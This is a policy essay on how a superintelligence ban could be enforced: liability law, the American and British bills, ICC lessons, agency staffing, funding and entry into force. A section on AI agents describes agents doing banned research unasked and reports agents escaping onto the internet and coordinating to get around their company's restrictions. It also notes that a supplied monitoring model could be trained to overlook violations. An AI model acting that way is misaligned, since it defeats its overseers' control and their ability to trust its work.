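Civil liability lets victims sue after they have been harmed. Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* cites a British taskforce of legal experts, which concluded that businesses can already be liable under English law for AI harms they did not intend. In some circumstances, such as defective products, they may be liable even if they were not at fault. Civil liability suits limited harms like the wrecked hospital computers. For larger harms, the company's assets limit how much victims can recover. Japanese law made the operator of the Fukushima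 nuclear plant liable without a cap, but after the 2011 accident the government had to keep the company solvent so that it could pay.

Criminal liability puts the risk on individuals, since a chief executive would have to serve a prison sentence personally, while a company can treat a fine as a business expense. Suppliers can go to prison too. In 2005, a Dutch court sentenced the businessman Frans van Anraat to 15 years, raised to 17 on appeal, for selling Iraq an ingredient of mustard gas. A chip smuggler who knowingly supplied a secret AI project might face similar charges.

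Some campaigners, such as Aguirre (2026) in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, would make executives criminally liable only if their systems "cause significant harm". That makes sense for AI that stays legal under a treaty, but for superintelligence it would come too late. The law would have to punish attempts to build it, as the two bills now before legislators would.

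### The American and British bills

| | American bill | British bill |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcer | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence | The Home Secretary |
| Maximum penalty for a company | "Corporate death penalty" | A fine of £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, and loss of the models, code and hardware |
| Maximum penalty for a person | 20 years in prison | Life in prison |
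| Restriction on work short of superintelligence | A pause on advanced AI until safety rules exist | A ban on automated AI research |
| Status in early December 2026 | Not passed | Not passed |

The American department would have a cabinet seat and a board of scientific advisers. According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, it would monitor leading models, supervise the removal of dangerous abilities and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. A "corporate death penalty" usually means dissolving a company, which would be a stronger threat than a fine. But dissolving a company does not delete its models, so the department would have to secure them first.

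In September, Cappelletti (2026) wrote in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. It will lapse if Congress has not passed it by 3 January 2027, when the current Congress ends. Several employees of leading AI companies have endorsed the bill, although it could send their managers to prison. One of them, Google DeepMind engineer Swante Scholz, called an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the current path.

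ControlAI wrote the British bill with Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. The full text, ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, would make it a crime to try to build a superintelligence or to recklessly risk building one. The Home Secretary could send in inspectors and, on reasonable suspicion, order a company to suspend work, and could delegate these powers to another public body. The Home Secretary would also have to seek a worldwide ban and hold a ministerial meeting on it at least twice a year.

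The maximum fine would hurt an established company much more than a new one. A company with a turnover of £40 billion could face a £4 billion fine, plus up to £5.5 million for each day the breach continued. A start-up with rich investors but no sales would face at most £18 million, which would buy fewer than 1,000 H100s at 2025 prices. Losing its models and chips would punish a start-up more than the fine.

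The bill would be hard on researchers. Anyone who took part in activities that contributed to a company's offence would also be guilty unless they could show that they had not intended to take part, could not reasonably have known, and had taken all reasonable steps to avoid it. An engineer who meant no harm but should have realised what the project was would have no defence. The court would consider seniority only in sentencing. It would be fairer to limit the offence to people who knew or deliberately avoided finding out, and to make executives prove that they had taken precautions.

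Whistleblowers would get anonymous channels, and retaliating against them would be a crime. But the offences take effect after three months, while the government has six months to set up this protection. The bill also grants immunity only from prosecution "under this Part", and the main offences are in other parts. An engineer who reported a project might still face charges for having worked on it. Parliament would need to correct this, because the people who know most about a secret project are usually the ones working on it.

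Neither bill would be enough to carry out the November 2025 draft. The British bill sets no limit on training computation and defines superintelligence as AI able to overcome the country's government, armed forces, intelligence services and police. Prosecutors would have to argue about what a model could do or might lead to, which is much harder than proving how much computation was used to train it.

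The British bill is unlikely to become law. Sobel introduced it on 8 September under a procedure that gives a backbench MP a few minutes to make the case for a new law, and Out-Law notes that such bills very rarely pass. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the government opposes the bill but is "exploring" narrower action on national security risks. Stan reported that the second reading was due on 13 November, but MPs probably did not debate the bill that day, because *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) described a debate six days later as the first on the subject in the Commons chamber.

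Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, which Sobel chairs, wants a different enforcer. Its report *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) calls for a single AI regulator with the power to enforce its rules, and for ways for people to seek redress. A specialist regulator would probably know more about AI than the Home Office, and it could become the national authority under a treaty.

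### What an international court could add

The International Criminal Court (ICC) tries individuals for genocide, war crimes, crimes against humanity and aggression. Pearce argues in *Enforcing an AI Moratorium*, a February 2025 post on the legal blog Opinio Juris, that the ICC could offer lessons for an AI treaty. The nuclear and chemical agencies deal mainly with governments, but private companies do most AI development. The ICC is the leading example of an international body that enforces rules against private persons.

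Pearce would borrow the International Criminal Court's principle of "complementarity", under which the court takes a case only if the responsible country is unwilling or unable to handle it properly. Most prosecutions would stay in national courts, and a government that wanted to keep a case at home would have to investigate it seriously. An AI treaty could also require its members, as the ICC does, to hand over suspects and evidence. This would be useful if a company had its managers in one country, its engineers in another and its chips in a third.

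The ICC has no police, so it depends on governments to arrest people. In 2009 it issued a warrant for Omar al-Bashir, then president of Sudan. When he visited South Africa, a member of the court, in 2015, the government let him leave despite a South African judge's order. Mongolia, another member, did not arrest Vladimir Putin when he visited in 2024. The Philippines did hand over its former president, Rodrigo Duterte, in 2025, but by then his family had fallen out with his successor. Governments tend to cooperate when it suits them, and they would have strong reasons not to hand over the head of a company they considered a national asset.

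The United States and China have never joined the International Criminal Court, and the United States has imposed sanctions on its judges and prosecutors. The court is also slow. It opened in 2002 and gave its first verdict in 2012, so a similar court could punish people for a banned training run but could hardly stop the run.

Pearce recognises some of these limits and thinks governments are unlikely to put dangerous AI development under an international criminal court. The ICC also tries only individuals, while AI rules would apply mainly to companies. International courts have very little experience of trying companies. One exception is the Special Tribunal for Lebanon, which fined a newspaper's parent company €6,000 for contempt in 2016.

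Adopting a rule from the treaties against aircraft hijacking would be simpler than setting up a court and would achieve much of the same result. Those treaties require a country that finds a suspect on its territory either to extradite that person or to refer the case to its own prosecutors. If an AI treaty had this rule, an executive who fled abroad would risk arrest in every member country.

### A company that trains abroad

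Suppose a London company rents 20,000 H100s in a country outside the treaty and starts a banned training run there. The host country has not breached the treaty, because it never joined. The company may have committed a crime, depending on whether British law covers what it does abroad.

Britain's chemical weapons law covers British citizens and companies wherever they act. The superintelligence bill is weaker because it exempts activities carried out wholly abroad. If a company's engineers in London designed a training run and controlled the chips abroad remotely, the company could be guilty because a substantial part of the work would take place in Britain. If it moved the whole team overseas first, it would probably escape liability. A treaty could prevent this by requiring its parties to punish their companies, and any foreign firms those companies control, for banned training anywhere.

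The company might also try to sell the finished model in countries that follow the treaty. Pearce calls this the "Lax AI Regulation Loophole" and argues that a company should not profit in one country from work that was unlawful in another. Parties could close the loophole by banning the use of such models and sharing evidence about how developers trained them.

British police could arrest managers in London and freeze the company's accounts, but they could not enter the foreign data centre. If ministers knew about the run and did nothing, Britain would have failed in its own duty. If the company hid it well and ministers acted as soon as they found out, only the company and its managers would be to blame.

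### A government that orders the breach

If a defence minister secretly tells a company to train a banned model for the army, the law on state responsibility treats the company's conduct as the state's own, because the company acted on the state's instructions. The state must stop the training run and make good any damage. Proving that the order existed would be harder, since the people who hold the evidence work for the accused government.

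National law would help little while that government stayed in office. The British bill would ban the state itself from building a superintelligence. But the part with the penalties and inspection powers does not expressly apply to the Crown, and British statutes normally bind the Crown only if they make that clear. The Home Secretary would also have to investigate a cabinet colleague. In the United States, a president could pardon everyone involved for any federal crimes, and could claim immunity for official acts under a 2024 Supreme Court ruling.

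Foreign courts would have trouble too, because international law protects serving presidents, prime ministers and foreign ministers from prosecution abroad. An international court can have the power to try them, so it would be most useful when a government ordered the breach. But it would also get the least cooperation then, because the same government would be holding the suspects.

A treaty could require national laws with no time limit on prosecution, since officials do not stay in power for ever. An engineer deciding whether to obey would then know that a later government might bring charges. These laws should treat people who followed orders more leniently than those who gave them, and give full immunity to anyone who reported the project early. The November draft's offer of asylum would also help.

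### AI agents that do banned research unasked

Suppose a company tells a group of AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) to make its software run faster. Over a weekend, without anyone asking them to, the agents devise and test a much cheaper way of training general-purpose AI, which the treaty bans.

A court cannot punish the agents, because the law does not treat them as persons. The British bill's ban on automated AI research applies only to people who intend it, so the managers would not be guilty of that offence. They might be guilty of recklessness if there was a substantial risk of helping to create a superintelligence and a reasonable developer would not have taken that risk. The court would consider how foreseeable the risk was and whether the company had ignored warnings. The American bill, as Sanders's office describes it, would punish anyone who "attempts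 to violate or circumvent" the ban, so it might not cover an accident.

Developers will find it harder to claim that a breach surprised them after the events of 2026. According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, more than 1,000 OpenAI agents got onto the internet on their own, exchanged tens of thousands of messages and worked together to get around the company's restrictions. The office says OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice.

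Prison would be too harsh for a company that had taken proper precautions and reported the research at once. It would also encourage the next company to delete the evidence. ControlAI's draft handles this well. It requires a scheme to reduce developers' fear of prosecution if they report accidents and can show they took the required precautions. The company should still lose the results, and pay for any harm even if nobody was reckless, because it chose to run the agents and profits from them. Its government would be in breach only if it had supervised the company badly or failed to act on the report.

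None of this works if the company doesn't know what its agents are doing, so a treaty would need to require it to keep records of their work. The company would also have to check those records often, because in two weeks 10,000 H100s could perform 12 times the computation that the Strict Threshold allows for a single training run.

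## How the body would be led, staffed and paid for

Such records would be useful only if the treaty body's staff could understand them and report what they found without fearing for their jobs. Governments can weaken a treaty body without leaving it, by forcing out its head or not paying their dues. Both have happened to the OPCW. The United States led the removal of its first Director-General in 2002, and in November 2026 the organisation was missing a quarter of its budget, mainly because the United States was behind on its dues.

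### Appointing and recalling the Director-General

Under the September 2025 draft from If Anyone Builds It, the Executive Council appoints the Director-General for four years, may renew the appointment once, and can recall the Director-General by a two-thirds vote. Most parties would therefore have no vote on who runs the agency. The OPCW's Director-General also serves a four-year term that can be renewed once, but the full conference makes the appointment on its council's recommendation.

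The draft lists no grounds or procedure for recalling the Director-General. This matters more than it would at the OPCW, because this Director-General could lower the limits on training and chips overnight. Companies and governments with billions of dollars at stake would want someone more accommodating in the job.

A renewable term adds to the pressure, since a Director-General who wanted a second term would have to keep two-thirds of the Council happy during the first. The prosecutor of the International Criminal Court serves a single nine-year term, which removes that pressure. A single term of six or seven years would suit the ISIA for the same reason, though its members might have to keep a mediocre head for longer.

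The draft would allow an American or Chinese official to head the ISIA. None of the OPCW's five heads has come from a permanent member of the Security Council, and the ISIA would do well to follow the same custom.

The November 2025 draft requires the United States and China to agree on the body's leader, which favours candidates who have offended neither government. If the two could not agree on a successor when a term ended, a deputy should serve until they did, so that someone could still use the emergency powers.

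### The removal of José Bustani

José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, became the OPCW's first Director-General in May 1997. The members reappointed him by acclamation in 2000, a year early, for a second term that would run until May 2005. In February 2002 the United States asked him to resign. It accused him of mismanaging the organisation's money, hiding information from its members and destroying staff morale.

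Bustani has said the real reason was that he wanted Iraq to join the Chemical Weapons Convention, which would have brought OPCW inspectors into the country and made it harder for the United States to argue for a war. The Acronym Institute (2002), a British disarmament group, wrote at the time that he had encouraged Iraq to join, and mentioned reports that the United States had threatened to stop paying its dues, which were more than a fifth of the budget. American officials insisted that the problem was his management, and both explanations could be true.

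The United States first went to the OPCW's council, where a motion asking Bustani to resign won 17 of the 28 votes it needed, with 5 against and 18 abstentions. The United States then called a special session of the full conference, where abstentions do not count. On 22 April 2002 the conference dismissed him, effective that day, by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. The 48 were 87% of the votes cast, but slightly less than half of the delegations present. Many European countries and India voted for the motion, while Brazil, China and Russia were among those against, according to Brugger (2002).

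He took the case to the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization (ILO), which hears employment disputes from many international bodies. The OPCW argued that the tribunal could not review a political decision by its highest body. In July 2003, the tribunal held in *Judgment No. 2232* that cutting short an official's contract is an administrative decision, even when the reasons for it are political.

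The tribunal accepted that the OPCW had called the special session correctly, but found the stated reason, a "lack of confidence" in Bustani, extremely vague. It reasoned that officials would be open to political pressure if members could dismiss the head at their "unfettered discretion". A dismissal for grave misconduct might be lawful, but only if the accused could first present a defence to an independent and impartial body. Bustani had answered the accusations, but not to such a body.

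The OPCW had to pay Bustani his salary up to May 2005 and €50,000 for the harm he had suffered. He did not ask for his job back. By the time he won, almost 15 months after his dismissal, a successor was in office and the United States had invaded Iraq, so the ruling came too late to protect the inspectors' independence. The money also came from the OPCW rather than the governments that had voted to remove him, so it would hardly deter them from doing the same again.

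Dismissing a Director-General would be easier at the ISIA than at the OPCW. Ten votes in the ISIA's Council would be enough, and a great power would find it easier to win over nine other governments than the 47 that voted with the United States to remove Bustani from the OPCW. The Council would also have an express power of recall, which Bustani argued the OPCW's conference lacked, so a dismissed head would have a weaker case in court. However, a government that lost the vote in the Council could not try again in the full conference, as the United States did, because the draft gives the power only to the Council.

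### Keeping the head independent and answerable

*Casenote*, a legal commentary on the judgment, points out that the head of an international organisation is both its employee and an office holder. As an employee, the head should get a fair hearing, which takes time, but a head with emergency powers may need to lose them within hours.

The treaty could separate suspension from dismissal. The Council could suspend a Director-General on full pay by a two-thirds vote and hand the job to a deputy. Three independent judges would then have perhaps 30 days to hear the charges and publish their findings. The Council could dismiss the Director-General only if the judges found misconduct, a refusal to carry out its decisions or a serious failure to do the job, so members who simply preferred someone else would have to wait for the term to end.

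The Director-General should also publish the reasons for every emergency change to the limits. If the reason was a new training method, the published version would have to leave out the details, since they might help somebody break the treaty. The Council and a few outside experts could see them.

Published reasons should include disagreement among the staff. In 2019 an OPCW employee's leaked assessment disputed how gas cylinders had reached the scene of the attack in Douma. The OPCW stood by its finding that chlorine had probably been used, but Russia cited the leak for years as evidence of a cover-up. An inspector who disagrees with a report should be able to attach a dissent to it, as judges do, so that nobody can later claim the disagreement was hidden.

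Outside auditors check the OPCW's accounts, and the ISIA would need outside auditors too. But checking the accounts would not show whether inspectors would notice a hidden data centre. The OPCW tests the laboratories it relies on by sending them samples containing chemicals they must identify, and laboratories that do badly can lose their status. Auditors could test the ISIA by hiding a few racks of chips in a country that had agreed to help, and seeing how long the inspectors took to find them. The auditors should report to the conference rather than to the Director-General, who would be tempted to hide a bad result.

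Officials also need some immunity from prosecution, or a government could arrest an inspector for an unwelcome finding. This immunity usually covers only their official acts, and the organisation can waive it. In August 2005 UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan waived it for Alexander Yakovlev, a procurement officer, who pleaded guilty in New York to fraud and money laundering over payments from UN contractors. An ISIA inspector who sold a company the date of a surprise visit should also face prosecution. The Council, or a panel of judges, would have to decide whether to waive the Director-General's immunity.

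### What the staff would need to know

The September draft names seven divisions for the secretariat but does not describe their staff. The work seems to require the skills below.

| Division | Skills it would need |
|---|---|
| Chip Tracking and Manufacturing Safeguards | Chip manufacturing, customs work, stocktaking |
| Chip Use Verification Safeguards | Data-centre engineering, computer security, experience of large training runs |
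| Research Controls | Knowledge of current AI research, interviewing |
| Information Consolidation | Analysis of satellite images, trade records and intelligence reports |
| Technical Reviews | Testing models, estimating how much computation a dangerous one would need |
| Administration and Finance | Accounting, recruitment, purchasing |
| Legal and Compliance | Treaty law, export controls, handling of evidence |

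The Director-General could create and disband divisions without the Council's approval. This would help if the technology changed, but it would also let a Director-General close a division whose findings were inconvenient. The Council should have to approve any closure.

Most of these people need not come from AI companies. A customs officer can learn to check the serial numbers on chips, and the nuclear and chemical agencies have trained people to conduct interviews and check inventories for decades. The hardest posts to fill would be those in Research Controls and Technical Reviews, and some in Chip Use Verification, because they require people who could do the banned research themselves, a small group that Scher and colleagues estimate at thousands or tens of thousands.

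If the secretariat had 300 such posts, it would need to hire 6% of a pool of 5,000 experts, or 1% of a pool of 30,000. Hiring that many is possible, but the inspectors would often be visiting former colleagues. Many of the experts work for a few companies in the United States and China, so an agency that wanted specialists from Africa or Latin America would have to train some of them.

The secretariat could manage with fewer experts if it used AI to read training records and flag anything odd. But it should not use a model supplied by a company it was inspecting, because the company could have trained the model to overlook certain things. An openly available model running on the agency's own computers would be safer, if the agency's staff tested it thoroughly.

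### Competing with AI companies for staff

| Employer | Post and year | Yearly pay |
|---|---|---|
| OPCW | Director of Verification, 2026 | About $191,000 |
| American civil service | Top of the ordinary pay scale, 2026 | Just under $200,000 |
| Britain's AI Security Institute | Technical staff, 2025 | £65,000 to £145,000 |
| Anthropic | Typical research posts, 2025 | About $315,000 to $560,000, plus shares |
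| OpenAI | Average for all employees, 2025 | Shares worth about $1.5 million, plus salary |

The OPCW figure comes from *Director, Verification (D-2) (Re-opened)*, an advertisement for one of the organisation's most senior jobs, which estimates the pay at $15,952 a month. An inspector, graded P-3 (a middle rank) in the OPCW's *Inspector (P-3)*, earns roughly half as much. An ordinary researcher at a leading AI company can earn several times as much as the director, who is in charge of checking the world's chemical weapons. International officials usually pay no national income tax, which narrows the gap a little.

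Some people would accept the lower pay because they believe in the work, as staff at the national testing institutes already do. The ISIA could also set its own pay scale. If 300 specialists cost $500,000 each, the total would be $150 million a year, the price of about 5,000 H100s. But other staff might resent colleagues who earned more than the Director-General, and poor countries would ask why they should help pay such salaries.

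The treaty would probably shrink the pay gap. Companies pay researchers so much because they hope to profit from more powerful models, and a ban would stop most of that work. Thousands of researchers might then be looking for jobs. The shortage of specialists would be worst before that, while governments were preparing the treaty and companies were still hiring. During that period, governments could hire a core of specialists on guaranteed contracts, at their own expense, and transfer them to the agency later.

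### Whose side the inspectors are on

The quickest way to find experts is secondment, in which a government or company lends an employee and usually keeps paying the salary. Secondees who expect to return to their old jobs have a reason not to embarrass the government or company that lent them. The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids OPCW staff to take instructions from any government, but secondees may know what their government or employer wants without being told. Secondees could safely train inspectors or design equipment. They should take no part in findings about their own country or employer, and the agency should pay them while they work for it.

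The OPCW calls itself a "non-career organisation" in *Policy and Legal Coordination Officer*, another job advertisement. It starts professional staff on fixed-term contracts, two years for this post, and generally limits their total service to seven years. Rotation keeps inspectors from growing too close to the sites they visit, and it would also suit AI, where knowledge goes out of date quickly. But the OPCW loses people just as they become experienced, and inspectors who know they must leave may seek their next job at the companies they inspect.

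The ISIA could bar former inspectors from working for AI companies for a year or two, but it would have to pay them in the meantime. If 40 specialists left each year and each received $300,000 for one year, this would cost $12 million a year. The expense would be worth it, because a company could otherwise hire someone who knows exactly how its rivals, or its government's rivals, hide things.

#### Refusing inspectors by name

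Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the OPCW sends each member a list of its inspectors, and a member can refuse any of them within 30 days. Governments value this right because an inspector might be a spy or a former employee of a competitor. Once the OPCW has announced an inspection, the host can no longer object to anyone on the team.

Governments can also misuse their right to refuse inspectors. In September 2023 Iran barred several experienced IAEA inspectors, who made up about a third of the agency's core team for the country. Under an AI treaty, a government could refuse the few specialists able to recognise a disguised training run and accept everyone else. The treaty could limit each country to a small number of refusals and let the Council step in if too few specialists remained. It should also ban countries from refusing all inspectors of a particular nationality.

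#### Security clearance and private interests

A government that admitted inspectors to a military data centre would want to know that they could keep secrets. Governments usually rely on security clearances for this, but requiring national clearance would let each government control which of its citizens the agency could employ. The American government began checking the loyalty of Americans at international organisations in 1953. UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, declined to renew the contract of Peter Duberg, who had refused to answer the investigators' questions. He challenged the decision at the ILO tribunal and won. The ISIA would do better to vet its own staff, using information from several governments, and to limit how much any one inspector can see.

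Conflicts of interest would be harder to deal with than at the OPCW, because many AI researchers own shares in the companies they have worked for. A change in the training limits could make those shares worth much more or almost nothing. Recruits should have to sell them. If they can't, because the company is private or its rules forbid it, a trustee could hold the shares and give any later gain to the agency. Nobody should inspect a former employer until several years after leaving it, and senior staff should publish their interests.

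Opinions about the ban could bias staff, as money could. A recruit who had campaigned for the ban might read every ambiguous record as a violation, while one who thought it foolish might ignore violations. The agency could not exclude everyone with an opinion, because almost everyone in the field has one, but it could put people with different views on the same team and require them to sign a joint report.

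### What the nuclear and chemical agencies cost

| | IAEA | OPCW |
|---|---|---|
| Regular budget for 2026 | €442.1 million | €82.9 million |
| Amount for verification | €171.4 million | €33.2 million |
| Employees | About 2,500 | About 500 |

The IAEA's budget figures come from *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025), and the OPCW's come from its decision of last November (OPCW, 2025). The OPCW's budget covers 210 planned inspections of chemical plants in 2026. These are small sums for governments. The IAEA's whole verification programme costs about as much as 6,000 H100 chips.

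Both budgets are also shrinking after inflation. The IAEA's members froze its budget in 2026 at the previous year's level, and the agency plans to keep it there in 2027. The G-77 and China (2026), a group of developing countries, complained that the second freeze amounts to another cut of 3.8%. Two such cuts reduce what the agency can buy by about 7%, while the amount of nuclear material it has to check grows. The OPCW's budget for 2026 is about 5% below the €87.6 million the OPCW (2024) proposed for 2025.

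A budget freeze would hurt an AI agency more, because the number of chips to track might rise quickly. The members could agree in advance on a formula that increases the budget with the number of registered chips and monitored sites. The November draft also needs a rule for years when the United States and China cannot agree on a budget. The simplest rule would be to continue the last agreed budget, adjusted for inflation.

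### What each country would owe

Under the September draft, the parties would fund the ISIA's regular budget through compulsory payments called assessed contributions. The draft bases its scale for these payments on the UN's, which starts with each country's share of world income and gives discounts to countries that are poor or heavily in debt. Each country pays between 0.001% and 22% of the UN's budget, but the ISIA's Council would set its own minimum and maximum shares.

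Neither MIRI draft contains a budget. An agency that spent $1 billion a year, roughly twice the IAEA's regular budget, might employ 300 specialists at $500,000 each and 2,700 other people at an average cost of $200,000. Staff would take $690 million, leaving $310 million for equipment, buildings and travel.

| Country | Share on the UN scale | Yearly payment |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 22% | $220 million |
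| China | 20% | $200 million |
| Japan | 6.9% | $69 million |
| India | 1.1% | $11 million |
| Smallest contributors | 0.001% | $10,000 |

These payments assume that every UN member joins. If countries that owe 10% of the UN's budget stayed out, the rest would have to cover their share. With a ceiling of 22%, the American payment would stay the same. China's would rise to the ceiling, or $220 million, and everybody else's would rise by about a sixth, so Japan would owe about $81 million.

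A ceiling on any one country's share of the budget helps the richest country most, but it also limits how much the agency depends on one government. The UN's ceiling was 25% until 2000, when the United States insisted on lowering it. Other countries needed a year to adjust, so the American broadcaster Ted Turner gave $34 million to cover the gap. China's share was then about 1% and has since risen with its economy. A scale that followed economic growth this closely would reflect changes in power, but the United States and China would still provide 42% of the money.

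#### Leaving safety research to donors

The September draft would also let the body accept voluntary contributions for AI safety research and for helping members to use safe AI. The IAEA relies heavily on voluntary contributions. Its plans for 2026 include €187.6 million of work, a quarter of the total, that its regular budget does not cover and that it hopes donors will fund.

Inspections under an AI treaty should never depend on donations, because donors can stop giving whenever they like. The OPCW pays for most of its work in Syria from voluntary contributions, and *Chemical Security Is National Security* (Koblentz 2026) reports that the United States has halted funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons.

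The draft follows that rule for inspections, but it leaves safety research to donors, which is a mistake. Lifting the ban would depend on progress in that research, so the ban could last much longer if nobody funded the research. AI companies would be the most willing donors, and they would want results showing that it was safe to resume development. The agency should pay for at least a core programme out of compulsory contributions. A tenth of the hypothetical budget would provide $100 million a year.

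### When a large contributor does not pay

The United States owed the UN $4.26 billion on 30 September 2026, according to Legis1's *US Arrears to the UN Reach $4.26 Billion Amid Funding Cuts* (2026). Of this, $1.31 billion was for the regular budget and the rest was for peacekeeping. The United States had already paid $725 million towards the regular budget that month. In October, an Indian diplomat complained that one country owed more than 90% of the regular budget's arrears, according to The New Indian Express' *India voices concern over UN's liquidity situation in 2026* (2026).

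Some of the US debt to the UN is deliberate policy. The Congressional Research Service's *United Nations Issues* (2026) describes how the United States is withdrawing from more than 30 UN bodies. But part of the debt would build up even under a president friendlier to the UN. The UN charges the United States 26.15% of the peacekeeping budget, while a 1994 American law caps payments at 25%, so the debt grows every year unless Congress makes an exception. Negotiators of an AI treaty should check that its contribution ceiling fits American law before they sign.

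Late payment also does damage. In early July the UN's finance chief said the organisation had no cash "beyond August", according to The Hitavada's *UN risks going broke by Aug end* (2026). China, which usually pays in the end, then still owed about $430 million for the year.

Inspection agencies now have the same problem. In June the IAEA had enough money to operate only until mid-August, and more than half of its members had not paid, according to the European Union's *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026). The United States and China owe 45% of its budget and have both increasingly paid late, according to nuclear-news' *Funding crisis leaves UN nuclear watchdog begging for resources* (2026). The OPCW's new head, Sabrina Dallafior, told members on 23 November that the organisation was in a "precarious situation". *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing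 budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026) reported that the OPCW might have to pause the destruction of banned munitions in Syria.

#### How long the money would last

The hypothetical ISIA would spend about $83 million a month. If it kept a tenth of its annual budget in reserve, about the proportion the OPCW aims for, it would start the year with $100 million. If the United States then paid nothing and every other country paid in full on 1 January, the agency would have $880 million and would run out in mid-November. If China did not pay either, the agency would have $680 million and would run out in early September. In practice the money would run out sooner, because many countries pay late.

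The agency would need a reserve of $420 million to get through a year without either country's money. Members could build this up before the limits took effect, when the agency's costs would still be low. A large reserve would also help protect the Director-General from threats to withhold dues, like the one reported in the Bustani case, because the agency could operate for longer without the money.

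The agency should also be able to keep money that arrives late. Until June 2026, the UN had to return unspent funds to its members even if it had never received them. Critics quoted in Global Issues' *UN scraps rule forcing it to repay money it never received* (2026) called this rule "Kafkaesque". Similarly, OPCW dues that arrive too late to spend in the right year count as a surplus, and its conference has to decide what to do with them.

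#### Penalties for not paying

The usual penalty for not paying is weak. Under the UN Charter, a country loses its vote in the General Assembly when its arrears reach two years' contributions (quoted in CSIS's *What Is the U.S. Posture Toward the United Nations?*). The OPCW has a similar rule. The United States stopped paying UNESCO in 2011, lost its vote there in 2013 and left five years later without having paid. Under the November draft, suspending the American vote would leave China to run the agreement alone, which the United States would not accept.

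An AI treaty could use a stronger penalty, because its members would need the agency's approval for new training runs and chip transfers. The agency could withhold approval in any country more than a year behind with its payments. It could also require large data centres to switch off their chips if it could no longer afford inspections. Companies that lost money as a result would press their government to pay.

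This penalty would work best against a country that valued its supervised data centres and wanted to stay in the treaty. A government that already wanted to leave might use it as an excuse. The agency would still need people to check that the chips were off, so its reserve would have to cover at least that cost.

### Charging the owners of chips

The agency could instead collect a fee on AI chips. Raising $1 billion a year from 4 million H100s would require an annual fee of $250 per chip, less than 1% of the purchase price. The fee per chip would be lower if more chips were in use.

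There are precedents for charging whoever creates the need for inspection. OPCW members with chemical weapons to destroy reimburse some of the cost of checking them. The international funds that compensate victims of oil spills collect most of their money directly from companies that receive large amounts of oil by sea. The US nuclear regulator recovers nearly all of its budget from the companies it regulates.

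A fee on chip owners would move most of the cost to the United States. If owners paid in proportion to their share of the computing power in the world's largest AI supercomputers, American owners would pay about $750 million and Chinese owners about $150 million. This split seems fair, because inspectors would do most of their work where the chips are, but the American government would probably object. Poorer countries would gain most, since few of them have many chips.

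How the agency collected the fee would matter as much as its size. If national tax offices collected it, a hostile government could keep the money, just as it can withhold its dues. Collecting it when chips leave the factory would be safer, because inspectors would already be there. The agency could refuse to register a chip until the buyer had paid, and nobody could legally use an unregistered chip in a large cluster. Any inspection agreement with Taiwan would have to cover the fee too.

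A fee on new chips would also give the agency a financial interest in the industry it was meant to restrain. If the Council lowered the limits and companies bought fewer chips, the agency would lose income just as its inspectors had more to do. A yearly fee on chips already in use would provide steadier income, but that income would still fall if owners scrapped their chips. The companies that paid most might expect a say in how inspectors treated them, even without a seat on any council.

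The parties could reduce these risks by fixing the fee for several years at a time and letting it cover no more than half of the budget. Assessed contributions would provide the rest, and any extra income from a boom in chip sales would go into the reserve. An endowment would make the agency more independent, because neither governments nor companies could cut off its funding. But at a return of 4% a year, the endowment would need $25 billion to produce $1 billion annually, and governments that are behind on much smaller bills are unlikely to pay that much in advance.

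## How the plan would start, change and end

The agency would need much of its staff, money and equipment before the treaty entered into force, when it would begin to bind the states that had ratified it. A treaty normally specifies what must happen before it enters into force. Neither MIRI draft does, although several of their deadlines, including the 120 days for gathering chips into declared sites, are counted from entry into force.

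### Which ratifications would start it

Some treaties take effect once a set number of states have ratified them, and others only once particular states have. The ban on nuclear tests requires ratification by 44 named states, all of which took part in the negotiations and had nuclear reactors at the time. CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), from the body preparing to run the ban, lists the date of each ratification. Those dates show when the ban would have started under other treaties' rules.

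| Trigger | Treaty that uses it | When the test ban would have started | Nuclear-armed states bound that day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 ratifications, then 60 days | Miotti's 2023 draft | May 1997 | None, only Fiji and Qatar |
| 65 ratifications, then 180 days | Chemical Weapons Convention | March 2001 | Britain, France and Russia |
| The United States, Britain, Russia and 40 others | Non-Proliferation Treaty | Not yet | None |
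| 44 named states, then 180 days | The test ban itself | Not yet | None |

A treaty that needs only a few ratifications can take effect quickly, but it may not bind any of the states that matter. If every state on a long list must ratify, any one of them can block the treaty. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty requires ratification by 44 named states, and nine are missing: the United States, China, Russia, India, Pakistan, North Korea, Israel, Iran and Egypt. Russia ratified in 2000 but revoked its ratification in 2023, blaming the American failure to ratify. Peace and Health Blog's *30 years later* (2026) recounts that some negotiators objected in 1996 that the requirement would endanger the treaty.

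Some of the states that have not ratified the treaty have set conditions for doing so. Israel wants better monitoring in the Middle East first, and Egypt objects to treating all the states that have not ratified alike, according to Reaching Critical Will's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty languishes amidst geopolitical standoffs*. Others have tied their decision to that of the United States, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

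An AI treaty should therefore require ratification only from states without which its limits would be pointless. The United States and China qualify, since a ban without them would miss most of the hardware. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea matter to the chip supply, but if the treaty required their ratification, each could demand concessions in return. The United States and China would have other ways to persuade them to join.

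The 1967 treaty that keeps nuclear weapons out of Latin America set demanding conditions for taking effect, but any state could waive them for itself and be bound at once. An AI treaty could similarly let early members start registering chips and protecting whistleblowers, while the limits on training would take effect only after the United States and China joined.

### Working before the treaty takes effect

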